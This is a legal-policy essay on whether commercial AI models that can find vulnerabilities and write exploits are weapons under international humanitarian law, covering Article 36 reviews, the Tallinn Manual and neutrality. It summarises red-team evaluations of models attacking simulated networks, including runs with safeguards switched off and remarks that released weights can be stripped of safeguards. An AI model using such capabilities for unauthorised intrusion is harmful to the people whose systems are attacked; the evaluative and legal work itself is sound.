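# Whether general AI models with offensive cyber capability fall under weapons law

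## What the models can do and what weapons law asks

A general AI model is one that a company trains for many tasks, such as drafting letters, explaining tax forms and writing software, and sells or releases for civilian use. During 2026 several of these models also became able to find flaws in other people's software and write working attacks on them, with little human help. Such a model is clearly useful both to armed forces and to the people who defend computer networks.

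International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, including the tools a state uses. One part of it, weapons law, concerns whether a kind of weapon is lawful at all. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, obliges its parties to check whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. The treaty is older than the commercial internet and does not mention software, so a government lawyer deciding whether a general model is a weapon has to work from definitions that diplomats wrote with other things in mind. A company's export counsel faces a related problem, because many states control the export of arms and of some hacking tools, and the export rules use different terms.

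### From source code to a working exploit

All large programs contain mistakes. Some are vulnerabilities, which let someone make the software do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is code, or a sequence of commands, that uses a vulnerability. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be hard, because many vulnerabilities only crash a program, and modern operating systems have layers of defence that stop a crash from turning into anything worse.

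*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws in software. The researchers placed a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment and gave the model a paragraph of instructions that amounted to a request to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test each guess, and produced either a report that it had found nothing or a bug report with a demonstration exploit. To divide the work, the researchers had the model rank the files by how likely each was to contain a flaw, then assigned separate copies of the model to different files. A final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and worth attention. In almost all cases, no human intervened after the initial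 instructions.

A single vulnerability often lets an attacker take only one forbidden action, such as reading restricted memory. An exploit writer combines several of these actions to gain control of the machine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's greatest concern in its internal testing was the model's ability to both develop these steps and join them into a complete attack.

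Breaking into an organisation takes more than one exploit. The intruder gets into one computer, collects passwords there, uses them to reach the next, and repeats this until he controls the network. A model can do this only if someone connects it to tools, typically a command line and a network connection, and to a program that feeds the result of each command back to it.

### The test results

Anthropic repeated an earlier experiment with Mythos Preview. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web-page code, and had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. In a second test, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a scale of five, where five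 means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached grade three once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached grade five on ten fully patched programs.

This is a company's account of its own product, and outsiders could check very little of it because more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched at the time of writing. Some independent support comes from professional security contractors, who reviewed 198 of the bug reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic also reported that after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, the model had failed to exploit any of the flaws there that an attacker could trigger remotely.

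Anthropic wrote that it did not explicitly train the model for these skills. It said they came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and the ability to work alone, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Any legal test based on what a maker designed a thing to do must account for this.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported its own trials in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. On isolated expert-level security puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI also tested it on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. The range, called The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.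 Over ten attempts, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of the ten attempts. But the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished the range too. The AI news site The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, after the April version had failed to solve it.

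By December 2026 the objection about weak defences had lost much of its force. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for two OpenAI models on a much harder range. Its builders spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps and planted no route for an attacker to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The models started with a network connection but no passwords, and had to gain administrator control of the research section of a fictional company. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours and $168.

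*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the limits of the result. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the public versions refuse such work. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. It was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, letting them reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The test still shows that a general model can find its own way through a network that competent people tried to secure, at a price trivial to any defence ministry, but it does not establish that a model would get through a defended military network.

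All of these models are closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and customers use the models online. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the range once in ten attempts,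 roughly matching Opus 4.6's performance in February. On 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, it never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models continued to lag by four to seven months, one as capable as Astra would appear between March and June 2027. AISI is uncertain whether the gap will change, and it has less evidence from ranges, where the lag was closer to seven months, than from single tasks.

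### Weapons law and the law of targeting

Suppose the defence ministry of a country at war buys access to a commercial model and directs it to disable the enemy's military logistics network, the computers that track fuel, ammunition and spare parts and schedule the convoys that carry them.

Weapons law judges a kind of weapon by its normal or expected use, before any particular battle. A weapon is unlawful if by its nature it causes unnecessary suffering to soldiers, if nobody can aim it at a military target or limit its effects as the law requires, or if a treaty binding on the state bans it, as treaties ban biological and chemical weapons. The law of targeting governs individual attacks. Those who plan an attack must direct it at military objectives, take precautions to spare civilians, and give it up if they expect civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.

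A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier who shoots a prisoner with it commits a war crime. The same distinction applies to software. A program that spreads from machine to machine, damages whatever it reaches and cannot be stopped might well be unlawful as a weapon. An exploit that works only on one type of warehouse server probably would not be, but the ministry would still break the law of targeting if it used that exploit against a hospital's stores.

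In IHL, "attack" means an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence, which is much narrower than "cyberattack" in everyday speech. If the ministry's model only copied the enemy's delivery schedules, most military lawyers would consider it espionage, even though newspapers would call it a cyberattack. Lawyers disagree about whether an operation counts as an attack if it shuts the logistics network down without damaging anything physical.

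The treaties on warfare have no rules written for cyber operations, so lawyers rely heavily on the *Tallinn Manual*. A group of international lawyers wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, and published a first edition in 2013 and a broader second one in 2017. It sets out what the group believed existing law requires, including definitions of cyber weapons and means of cyber warfare. As expert opinion, it binds no state, but many government lawyers start from it.

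Export lawyers start with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of some forty states that agree on lists of arms and of dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. Each member puts the lists into its own law and decides which exports to license. Since 2013 the lists have included certain items connected with intrusion software, the Arrangement's term for software that evades or defeats a device's protections in order to take or change data or run outside instructions. An item can need an export licence without being a weapon under IHL, and a government's decision that an item is a weapon does not add it to the export list.

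### A dangerous ability, a crime and a weapon

Much writing on AI and security uses the word "weapon" for anything with enough destructive potential. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, ranks AI models on a "Cyber Weapon Index", which measures how far a model can take an intrusion by itself. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, a threshold in the company's own safety rules. Both labels describe what a model can do, but they are not legal findings and do not establish when a programming assistant becomes a weapon in law.

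Criminal use of a model does not settle whether the model is a weapon. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers had combined software that security professionals use to test their clients' defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Breaking into a company's network this way is an offence under ordinary criminal law, and a court can convict the attacker without deciding how to classify the model. Similarly, defence ministries buy lorries without reviewing them as weapons, even though murderers have driven lorries into crowds.

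Whether something is legally a weapon depends on its role in fighting a war, and lawyers dispute how much of that role comes from its design and how much from its intended or actual use. Technical capability is a poor guide. A crude exploit that a ministry acquires to wreck one enemy server is a stronger candidate for the label than the most capable model in the world while a bank is using it to find holes in its own website. Test results do little to settle whether a model is a weapon, but they help the ministry's lawyers judge whether it would be lawful as one, because they are evidence of what the model will probably do when aimed at a target and of how well its operators can confine it.

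### The four things to classify

"The model" in the ministry's operation is really four things, and a lawyer can reach a different answer for each.

| Thing | What it is | Who controls it in the example | When it comes into being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model | The supplier | Before the ministry is involved |
| Hosted service | The model running on the supplier's computers, which customers reach online without receiving the weights | The supplier, under a contract with the ministry | When the supplier offers it for sale |
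| Configured agent | The model with the tools, instructions and targets that a user has given it, able to act over many steps | The ministry, within limits the supplier sets | When the ministry sets up the operation |
| Exploit | The code or commands that make use of a particular vulnerability | The ministry, through the agent | Possibly in the middle of the operation |

A hosted model differs from released weights mainly in how much control the supplier keeps. A supplier that hosts its model can monitor how customers use it, change the safeguards and cut a customer off. Anthropic (2026), for instance, has security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights to the public, because anyone can copy the file, remove the safeguards and run the model on a private machine.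 The ministry in the example has bought access and never holds the weights. If it downloaded an open-weight model instead, it would have the file on its own computers, and no supplier could monitor or stop its use.

A civilian product first acquires a military task when someone configures it as an agent, and the same model weights might be summarising contracts for a law firm at the same time. Booz Allen argues that risk increasingly lies in the whole system of model, surrounding software, tools and degree of autonomy, and that tests of a model alone understate the danger. Booz Allen sells cyber services and so has reasons to stress danger, but the AISI trials support its argument on this point, since every run depended on AISI supplying a network connection, tools and a goal.

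Of the four, an exploit looks most like a traditional weapon, something made to affect a target. It is also the hardest to examine in advance. On Zero Energy, the models built and repaired their own tools as they worked, so a lawyer who inspected the agent before such an operation could not have inspected everything it would later use.

### What turns on the label

In IHL, "means of warfare" covers weapons and the equipment or systems used with them, though its exact scope is disputed. A method of warfare is a way of conducting hostilities, such as a tactic. For the ministry, the label's most immediate consequence is the duty of legal review, which the 1977 Protocol places on its parties. If the weights are a means of warfare, the lawyers have to start their review when the ministry chooses a product, and they will need technical information that the supplier may not want to give. If only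 the exploit counts, there may be nothing to review until the operation is under way. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed on Zero Energy, the whole intrusion would take less than a day, so a review that takes weeks could not be finished in time.

The label also affects the planning of the attack. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack must take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. If the configured agent is a means, the planners have to compare it with alternatives such as an exploit in the hands of a human operator, an agent that can reach only a fixed list of addresses, or perhaps an air strike on the depot. In the case of the router mistake on Zero Energy, the models used a path that the network's builders did not know was there. An agent in a real conflict might likewise find a path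 through a civilian company's systems, which is a risk to weigh in that comparison.

However, whether the agent counts as a means of warfare matters less here than it does for the duty of review. Even if the agent does not count, the exploit may, and letting software choose its own route to a target is arguably a method of warfare. The planners would then have to take much the same care because of the exploit or the method, provided that the operation is an attack in the legal sense.

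Neutrality law, which governs relations between states at war and states that stay out, is more awkward to apply. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, a state at war may not move convoys of munitions or supplies across neutral territory. A neutral government may not supply war material to either side, although it need not stop private firms from exporting arms. If weights are munitions, the ministry might break the ban on moving munitions by copying the file between two of its own data centres over a cable that crosses a neutral country. If the ministry instead uses a hosted service in a neutral state, the weights stay on the supplier's computers and only the ministry's instructions and the model's replies cross the border, but a reply may contain the exploit. The conventions do not require a neutral state to stop the warring parties from using its telegraph and telephone cables. The ministry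 would argue that this rule covers the replies, but its enemy would argue that they are munitions.

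## Establishing who must carry out a legal review

Before the ministry's lawyers can review the logistics agent, they have to establish whether anyone is obliged to review it, and from when. For most states, the answer is in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The government experts who prepared the negotiations in the 1970s were thinking of laser beams and radiological warfare, but they also foresaw an automated battlefield. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount this history in *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, the US military academy. Article 36 is a single sentence, and nearly every phrase in it matters for a commercial AI model.

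### Article 36, phrase by phrase

The article binds each "High Contracting Party", meaning a state that has joined the Protocol. Some governments wanted an international body to judge new weapons, but the idea found little support, so each state judges its own. The obligation applies in peacetime and in war.

A party must "determine" whether the law would prohibit the use of what it is acquiring, but the drafters prescribed no procedure for doing so. Lawand (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods*, argues that a party needs at least a formal, standing procedure. She wrote the guide for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes IHL. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, thinks an ad hoc committee or a single official is enough if they have the legal expertise.

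The review concerns "a new weapon, means or method of warfare", where "new" means new to the state. Lawand counts as new anything a state intends to acquire for the first time, even if others have long had it, so a model that has been on sale for a year is still new to a ministry that has never used it for fighting.

The duty starts at whichever of four stages comes first: "study, development, acquisition or adoption". Study covers research that a state does itself or pays a company or university to do, and Buchan accepts that a review at this stage can be light. Development, when engineers build and test prototypes, usually calls for a closer review. Acquisition means getting the weapon from another state or a company. Adoption means bringing the weapon into service, and a short check may be enough at this stage if the lawyers have done the earlier reviews.

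A state that buys a product also goes through the study stage, because its officials examine the product before choosing it. Lawand therefore wants the buyer to start its review while studying the offer, and in any case before signing. Tsagourias and Biggio (2022), in *The Regulation of Cyber Weapons*, think reviewing a cyber weapon is most useful when the state procures it for deployment, since many things determine whether a state ever uses what it studies. That is sensible advice about where to put the effort, but it does not let a party ignore the earlier stages.

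The reviewers ask whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". If the law prohibits it in all circumstances, as with poison, the state must give the weapon up. If the law prohibits it only in some, the weapon can go into service with conditions, which the reviewers write into the rules of engagement or the operating instructions. They assess normal or expected use, so they need not foresee every misuse. The law would probably prohibit the logistics agent only in some circumstances. The reviewers might clear it for a closed military network and forbid its use on one that also schedules deliveries to hospitals.

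Each party to Additional Protocol I must check whether a weapon's use would violate the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that state, including arms control treaties. Two parties with different treaty commitments can therefore review the same product and properly reach different results.

### Companies and their home states

Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI cannot be parties to the Protocol. A company that trains a general model for the public has no duty to conduct an Article 36 review, even if it knows that the model can write exploits and even if one of its customers is a defence ministry. The company can still provide evidence for a review. Goussac and Liivoja point out that developers often hold performance data that a reviewer could use, but that contracts and proprietary claims can make it hard to share. A ministry that wants the data would be wise to negotiate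 access before signing a contract.

It is harder to say whether the company's home state must carry out a review. Buchan's answer depends on the meaning of "study". He argues that a state studies a weapon as soon as it scrutinises it to meet a legal obligation of its own, for example when national law requires officials to decide on an export licence. He adds that states must stop firms on their territory from developing or supplying weapons that cannot comply with IHL, such as indiscriminate software.

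Britain is a party to the Protocol, and its AISI tests general models for offensive cyber capability, which would interest an army. A broad reading of Article 36 would cover this testing and much other government work on AI. But the article concerns the study of a weapon, means or method of warfare, and AISI was measuring the dangers of civilian products. Buchan's own discussion of police equipment supports the narrower reading. He says that when a state develops surveillance software for domestic policing, the review begins once officials decide that the software would be useful in armed conflict. By the same reasoning, AISI's tests do not trigger Britain's duty, which would begin when its defence ministry read the results with military use in mind. Licensing officials who examine a general model are in much the same position as AISI, unless the product is plainly meant for war.

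A state that pays a company to adapt a model for breaking into enemy networks is funding the study of a weapon, so the state owes the review even though the company does the work. A grant for general AI research does not count as the study of a weapon. If the company's home state adopts the model for its own forces, it owes a review like any other buyer.

### Off-the-shelf software and other states' reviews

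Article 36 has no exemption for ordinary commercial goods. Lawand's guide covers weapons that a state buys "off-the-shelf" as well as those built to a military specification. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano argue in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that software should also go through review when a state acquires it for use in conflict, even if nobody wrote it for military purposes.

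The duty to carry out a legal review therefore depends more on the buyer's purpose than on the purchase itself. A defence ministry that subscribes to a model so that its clerks can summarise contracts has bought an office tool and does not have to review it. If its cyber command later proposes using the same subscription against an enemy's logistics network, the ministry has begun studying a new means or method of warfare and must review it, even if it pays nothing more.

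A subscription is hard to describe as an "acquisition" because the ministry receives neither an object nor a file. Goussac and Liivoja observe that armed forces acquire some AI systems more like services than goods, which complicates a review process built around a single purchase. A ministry that claimed to have acquired nothing would still have a weak case for skipping a legal review, because "adoption" covers whatever it takes into service, however it was obtained, and "study" covers the examination beforehand.

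The ministry must do its own review even if an ally already uses the same model for the same purpose with its lawyers' approval. The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013) takes the position that a supplying state's assessment can help the buyer but does not relieve it of the duty, and that one state's finding does not bind another. Lawand takes the same view of a vendor's assurances. In practice, Britain reviews equipment even when another state's forces already use it.

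One reason for the rule is that states have different treaty commitments. Another, given by Buchan, is that the buyer may combine the product with means or methods that the first reviewer never considered. This is almost certain with an agent, because each user supplies its own tools, instructions and targets. For example, the ally may have approved an agent confined to a short list of network addresses, while the ministry plans to let its agent search for a way into a network.

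### Tools for spying and for operations short of war

Governments do much of their hacking in peacetime, and Vestner and Borgesano exclude tools intended for use below the threshold of armed conflict from weapons reviews. The wording of Article 36 supports this view, since it covers weapons, means and methods of warfare. But a state at peace that is preparing for a possible war must review the tools it would use in one, because the duty depends on how the buyer expects to use a tool, regardless of when it was bought.

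Brown and Metcalf (2014), in *Easier Said than Done*, reach a similar conclusion on practical grounds. They consider it unworkable to treat every cyber technique as a weapon, and would ask what a capability's primary purpose is in its context. They say the great majority of cyber events fall below the level of an attack, so a system that reviewed every technique would spend most of its time on things that are not weapons.

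It is less clear whether an agent used for spying during a war needs a review. The ministry's agent might only copy the enemy's delivery schedules. If analysts use the schedules to estimate how long the enemy's fuel will last, the agent looks like an ordinary intelligence tool. If planners use them to choose which convoy to bomb, the agent is helping to find targets. Buchan counts decision-support systems as means of warfare when they inform targeting, even if humans make the final choice. On that view, the agent needs a review in the second case and perhaps not in the first, even though it gives the same commands on the same network in both.

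An agent with the administrator control to copy a database can usually delete it too. If a ministry buys an agent for espionage and already has a plan to wreck the network with it, the ministry expects both uses and should review the agent for both.

### States outside the Protocol

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States, home to Anthropic and OpenAI, has not, and neither has Israel. Whether they must carry out a review depends largely on customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. A custom forms when states follow a practice widely and consistently because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*.

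The treaty's 170 members do not easily prove that its rule is custom, because of the "Baxter paradox", named after the lawyer Richard Baxter. When so many states belong to a treaty, their conduct may show only that they are complying with it, and few states remain outside it whose conduct could be evidence of custom. International courts have sometimes avoided this problem by treating very wide and representative membership as itself evidence of custom. The argument is stronger when successive treaties contain the same rule, and Buchan counts the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which renounced small explosive projectiles, as an earlier treaty with a duty of review. That seems generous, because in the passage Lawand reproduces, the parties only reserve the possibility of reaching an understanding about future inventions and do not undertake to examine their own.

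Buchan sees two obstacles to a customary rule. Most parties do not appear to conduct the reviews that Article 36 requires. Fewer than 20 states are known to do so, according to *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article in The Strategist that he cites. States tend to keep their reviews secret, so the true number may be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to amount to general practice among the parties.

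The other obstacle to a customary duty is the practice of non-parties, which carries special weight because no treaty compels them to review weapons. Buchan finds only two that are known to do so, the United States and Israel, and neither accepts that custom requires it. The US Department of Defense's *Cyber Operations* (2015), a chapter of its Law of War Manual, covers the review of weapons that employ cyber capabilities, but the manual presents legal review as department policy. The United States has also told other governments that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls legal review the best instrument for ensuring that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call it a customary duty.

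Some governments disagree. Costa Rica declared in 2023 that the obligation is customary, binds all states and extends to cyber tools, according to *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare* from the CCDCOE, the centre behind the Tallinn Manual. The Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* reports that the military lawyer William Boothby and a manual on air and missile warfare both support a middle position, a customary duty narrower than the one in Article 36.

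Natalia Jevglevskaja, in *Weapons Review Obligation under Customary International Law*, finds too little state practice and *opinio juris* to establish the full duty in customary law, or even a narrower duty to review weapons before fielding them. The ICRC, which would like every state to conduct reviews, left the rule out of its 2005 study of customary IHL, as Tsagourias and Biggio note. The public record better supports Jevglevskaja's position, though it doesn't include secret reviews.

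In 2019 the ICRC argued that the duty to review new weapons also follows from Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. The United States and Israel have both joined the conventions. Australia, the Netherlands and Switzerland share the ICRC's view. Lawand had earlier made a simpler version of the argument, that because states may not use illegal weapons, a state that takes its obligations seriously has to check whether its weapons are legal.

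Buchan accepts that Common Article 1 requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but the duty he derives from it is narrower than Article 36's. It requires review only before adoption, whereas Article 36 requires it from the study stage, and it tests the weapon against IHL alone. He cites Jevglevskaja, who calls it "fallacious" to treat the two duties as identical.

Lawand's version also does not show that checking weapons is compulsory in itself. A state that never checks its weapons but happens to use only lawful ones has not broken the ban on illegal weapons, though a party to the Protocol that did the same would have broken Article 36. The argument can bind the United States only if "ensure" means a duty to take precautions in advance. Buchan reads it that way, which is reasonable, but the American description of reviews as policy does not support that reading.

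### Tallinn Rule 110

Rule 110 in the second edition of the Tallinn Manual addresses the disagreement by splitting the duty into two limbs. Limb (a) requires all states to ensure that the cyber means of warfare they acquire or use comply with the IHL rules that bind them. Limb (b) applies only to parties to the Protocol. It restates Article 36 for cyber operations, so the duty starts at the study stage, covers methods as well as means, and requires review against international law as a whole. Austria's 2024 national position, reproduced in the CCDCOE's *Means and methods of cyber warfare*, contains a sentence very close to limb (a).

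The experts disagreed about what limb (a) requires in practice, but a majority thought that advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review. If they are right, a state that is not party to the Protocol can meet its obligation by relying on a competent legal adviser, without a review committee or a procurement file.

The 2013 commentary to Rule 48, the forerunner of Rule 110, records no dissent on several other points. Reviewers judge a tool by the use the state expects at the time of the evaluation, and the state need not disclose the review. If a state is developing a tool for immediate operational use, the commander's legal adviser is responsible for saying whether it is lawful. In the commentary's example of software that degrades an enemy's radar, both the software and the rootkit, the concealed program that enables it to operate, need a review.

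This arrangement works better than a standing committee for exploits that an agent writes during an operation, but it assumes that the legal adviser can see the code before anyone uses it. If the ministry wants its adviser to review such exploits, it has to configure the agent to wait for his review before proceeding.

### The day of purchase

In this example, the ministry has already decided to use the model against the enemy's logistics network when it signs the contract. We assume that its lawyers regard the configured agent as at least a means or method of warfare, though that classification is open to argument.

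| Thing | If the state is a party to the Protocol | If the state is the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No separate review, because the ministry does not acquire the file | The same |
| Hosted service | Reviewed as a component of the agent, including the supplier's power to change or stop it | The same, if department policy covers the agent |
| Configured agent | Article 36 review, due before signature | Policy review if the agent is a weapon or weapon system; otherwise legal advice, on the majority view of limb (a) |
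| Exploit | Nothing specific to inspect yet; the agent's review considers what kinds it is likely to write | Nothing specific to inspect yet; lawyers examine it with the operation |

The supplier owes no review in either case. Its home state owes none merely because the company is there.

Doubt about whether an AI agent is a weapon does not justify a state party to Additional Protocol I in signing a contract for it before legal review. Lawand advises putting the question to the reviewing authority, and on her reading a ministry that consults its lawyers only after signing has acted too late. If the state never conducts the review, it has breached the Protocol, even if the operation later goes perfectly.

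The American position depends more on how an agent is classified. Buchan reads US policy as covering weapons and weapon systems but not other means or methods, so an agent that counts only as a method could go into service without a weapons review. Lawyers would still examine its use. In 2012 the US government described two stages of review, one for new weapons and another for each operation that employs them. If the department skipped the first stage, it would breach its own policy, but other states could not invoke a treaty duty of weapons review against it. They would have a stronger complaint if the agent later did something unlawful.

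## Testing a general model against the Tallinn Manual's definitions

The ministry's lawyers can apply Article 36 only if they know what counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. Additional Protocol I uses all three terms without defining them, and according to the negotiating records, the delegates did not try to. *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods* (Biller and Schmitt, 2019) reviewed the treaties, military manuals and expert commentaries and found definitions that overlap and sometimes conflict. The Tallinn Manual defines means and methods of cyber warfare in Rule 103 and a cyber attack in Rule 92.

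Both numbers come from the 2017 edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*. According to its introduction, the rules on armed conflict are still the opinion of the group that wrote the 2013 edition, with changes that the same group approved, so the older commentary remains a fair guide. NATO CCDCOE, the Estonian centre, announced a third edition, *Tallinn Manual 3.0*, in 2020. In September 2025 it still presented the 2017 text as current and described continuing work towards a practical reference source for cyber commands, but gave no publication date. A lawyer who relies on Rule 103 should check that it is still current.

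### Weapons, associated systems and methods

Rule 103 defines means of cyber warfare as "cyber weapons and their associated cyber systems", and methods as the tactics, techniques and procedures by which the parties conduct hostilities. According to the commentary, a cyber weapon is something "used, designed, or intended to be used" to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Means of warfare also include any device, equipment or software used, designed or intended to be used for a cyber attack. Austria's 2024 position paper, which the CCDCOE reproduces, has almost the same wording.

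The 2013 commentary, which Schmitt edited, uses the example of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one person's command, to explain the difference between means and methods. If a state uses a botnet to flood an enemy server with traffic until it stops responding, the botnet is the means and the flooding is the method. A method need not amount to an attack, so interfering with the enemy's communications can be a method of warfare even if it causes no injury or damage.

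The same commentary, but not the rule itself, requires that an object be under the attacking party's control to be a means of warfare. The internet that carries an attack to its target is therefore not one. The attacking party does not have to own the object, since a botnet of hijacked machines can be a means of warfare.

Both editions of the Tallinn Manual require more than the capability to cause harm. The 2013 definition covered tools "capable of causing" harm by their design, use or intended use, and the 2017 definition dropped the word "capable".

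### When disabling a network is an attack

Under Rule 92, a cyber attack is an operation, offensive or defensive, that one can reasonably expect to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. The harm need not occur in the target computer. If an intruder opens the gates of a dam, the operation is an attack because of the flood downstream, even if the control computer still works. Trivial damage does not count. An operation that a firewall stops is still an attack if it would probably have caused the harm otherwise.

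The word "damage" is hard for the ministry to apply, because its agent could disable the logistics network in several ways. All the experts would call it an attack if the agent made the pumps at a fuel depot overheat and catch fire. Most would also call it an attack if the agent overwrote the servers' built-in software so that the enemy had to replace circuit boards, because the majority in 2013 counted loss of function as damage when repair requires new physical parts. That majority split over cases where the enemy only has to reinstall the operating system. Just a few experts would call it an attack if the enemy only had to restore deleted convoy schedules from a backup. If the agent blocked the network's messages for a day and then let them through, most would say that existing law does not treat this as an attack.

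Biller and Schmitt report that by 2017 the group treated loss of function as damage if it was permanent or the system needed repair, but could not agree on whether any lesser loss counted. Governments also differ. Costa Rica counts even temporary encryption of data as an attack, while the Czech Republic looks for effects comparable to those of conventional weapons, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*.

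An agent with administrator control can do most of these things with a few more commands, so its status under Rule 103 depends on what the ministry wants it to do with that control. If its orders say only "disable the network", the ministry should assume that the operation is an attack, because the ministry has left the choice of method to the agent and can reasonably expect it to choose a destructive one at least some of the time.

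A harmless shutdown can also be part of a larger attack. The 2013 commentary gives the example of a cyber operation that switches off a target's defences before an air strike, and compares it to pointing a laser at the target to guide a bomb. If the ministry blocks the enemy's messages so that its own aircraft can strike the fuel convoys on the road, the law on attacks arguably applies to the blocking too.

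### Used, designed or intended

If the ministry decided to overwrite the servers' built-in software, most of the experts would call that an attack. The commentary joins its three tests with "or", so an item that passes any one of them is a means of warfare.

The first requirement is use, which covers far too much if read literally. Whenever the agent acts, the supplier's computers run the weights, so the weights are software "used" to conduct the attack. So are the operating system and the program that schedules work in the supplier's data centre. The requirement of control excludes most of this software. The ministry does not control the file of weights, and it controls the hosted service only in part. It can command its own sessions much as the owner of a botnet commands hijacked machines, but the supplier can end them at any moment. The 2013 commentary, in discussing captured enemy drones,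 refers to enough control to employ a system "as if it were its own". The ministry arguably has that much control over its sessions, but it does not have it over the whole service, which has millions of other customers. If the ministry ran an open-weight model on its own computers, it would control the file completely, and it would be hard to deny that the file was at least an associated system.

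Biller and Schmitt think that use alone should never make something a weapon. In their view, a rock that a soldier uses to hit an enemy is not a weapon, but a club carved for hitting people is. They worry that "means of warfare" would otherwise include almost anything. The wording of Rule 103 goes against their view, but the disagreement has little effect on an Article 36 review, because the ministry has to finish the review before the agent runs, when nobody has yet used it for anything. Past use matters mainly when a force adopts a tool that has already done damage elsewhere.

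An item meets the design test in Rule 103 only if someone designed it to cause damage, or for an operation likely to cause it. If the cyber skills of Mythos Preview are a by-product of general improvements, as Anthropic says, nobody designed the weights for attack. Knowing that a product will have a dangerous ability is different from designing it for attack, so this holds even if developers keep making such improvements after learning what they produce. Even deliberately training a model to write exploits would not settle the matter, since security firms need that skill to test their clients' defences.

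The ministry can also be a designer. When its staff choose the tools, write the instructions and enter the enemy's addresses, they are building something for a purpose, even if they did not build the model inside it. The configured agent therefore passes the design test.

Rule 103 does not require a human author, so it can cover an exploit that the agent writes during the operation, even though that exploit may not have one. An exception for machine-written code would exempt exactly the tools that a ministry is most likely to use. The code's function is usually clear from the code itself. The part that overwrites the servers is plainly for causing damage, while the part that gains access causes none and counts as an associated system.

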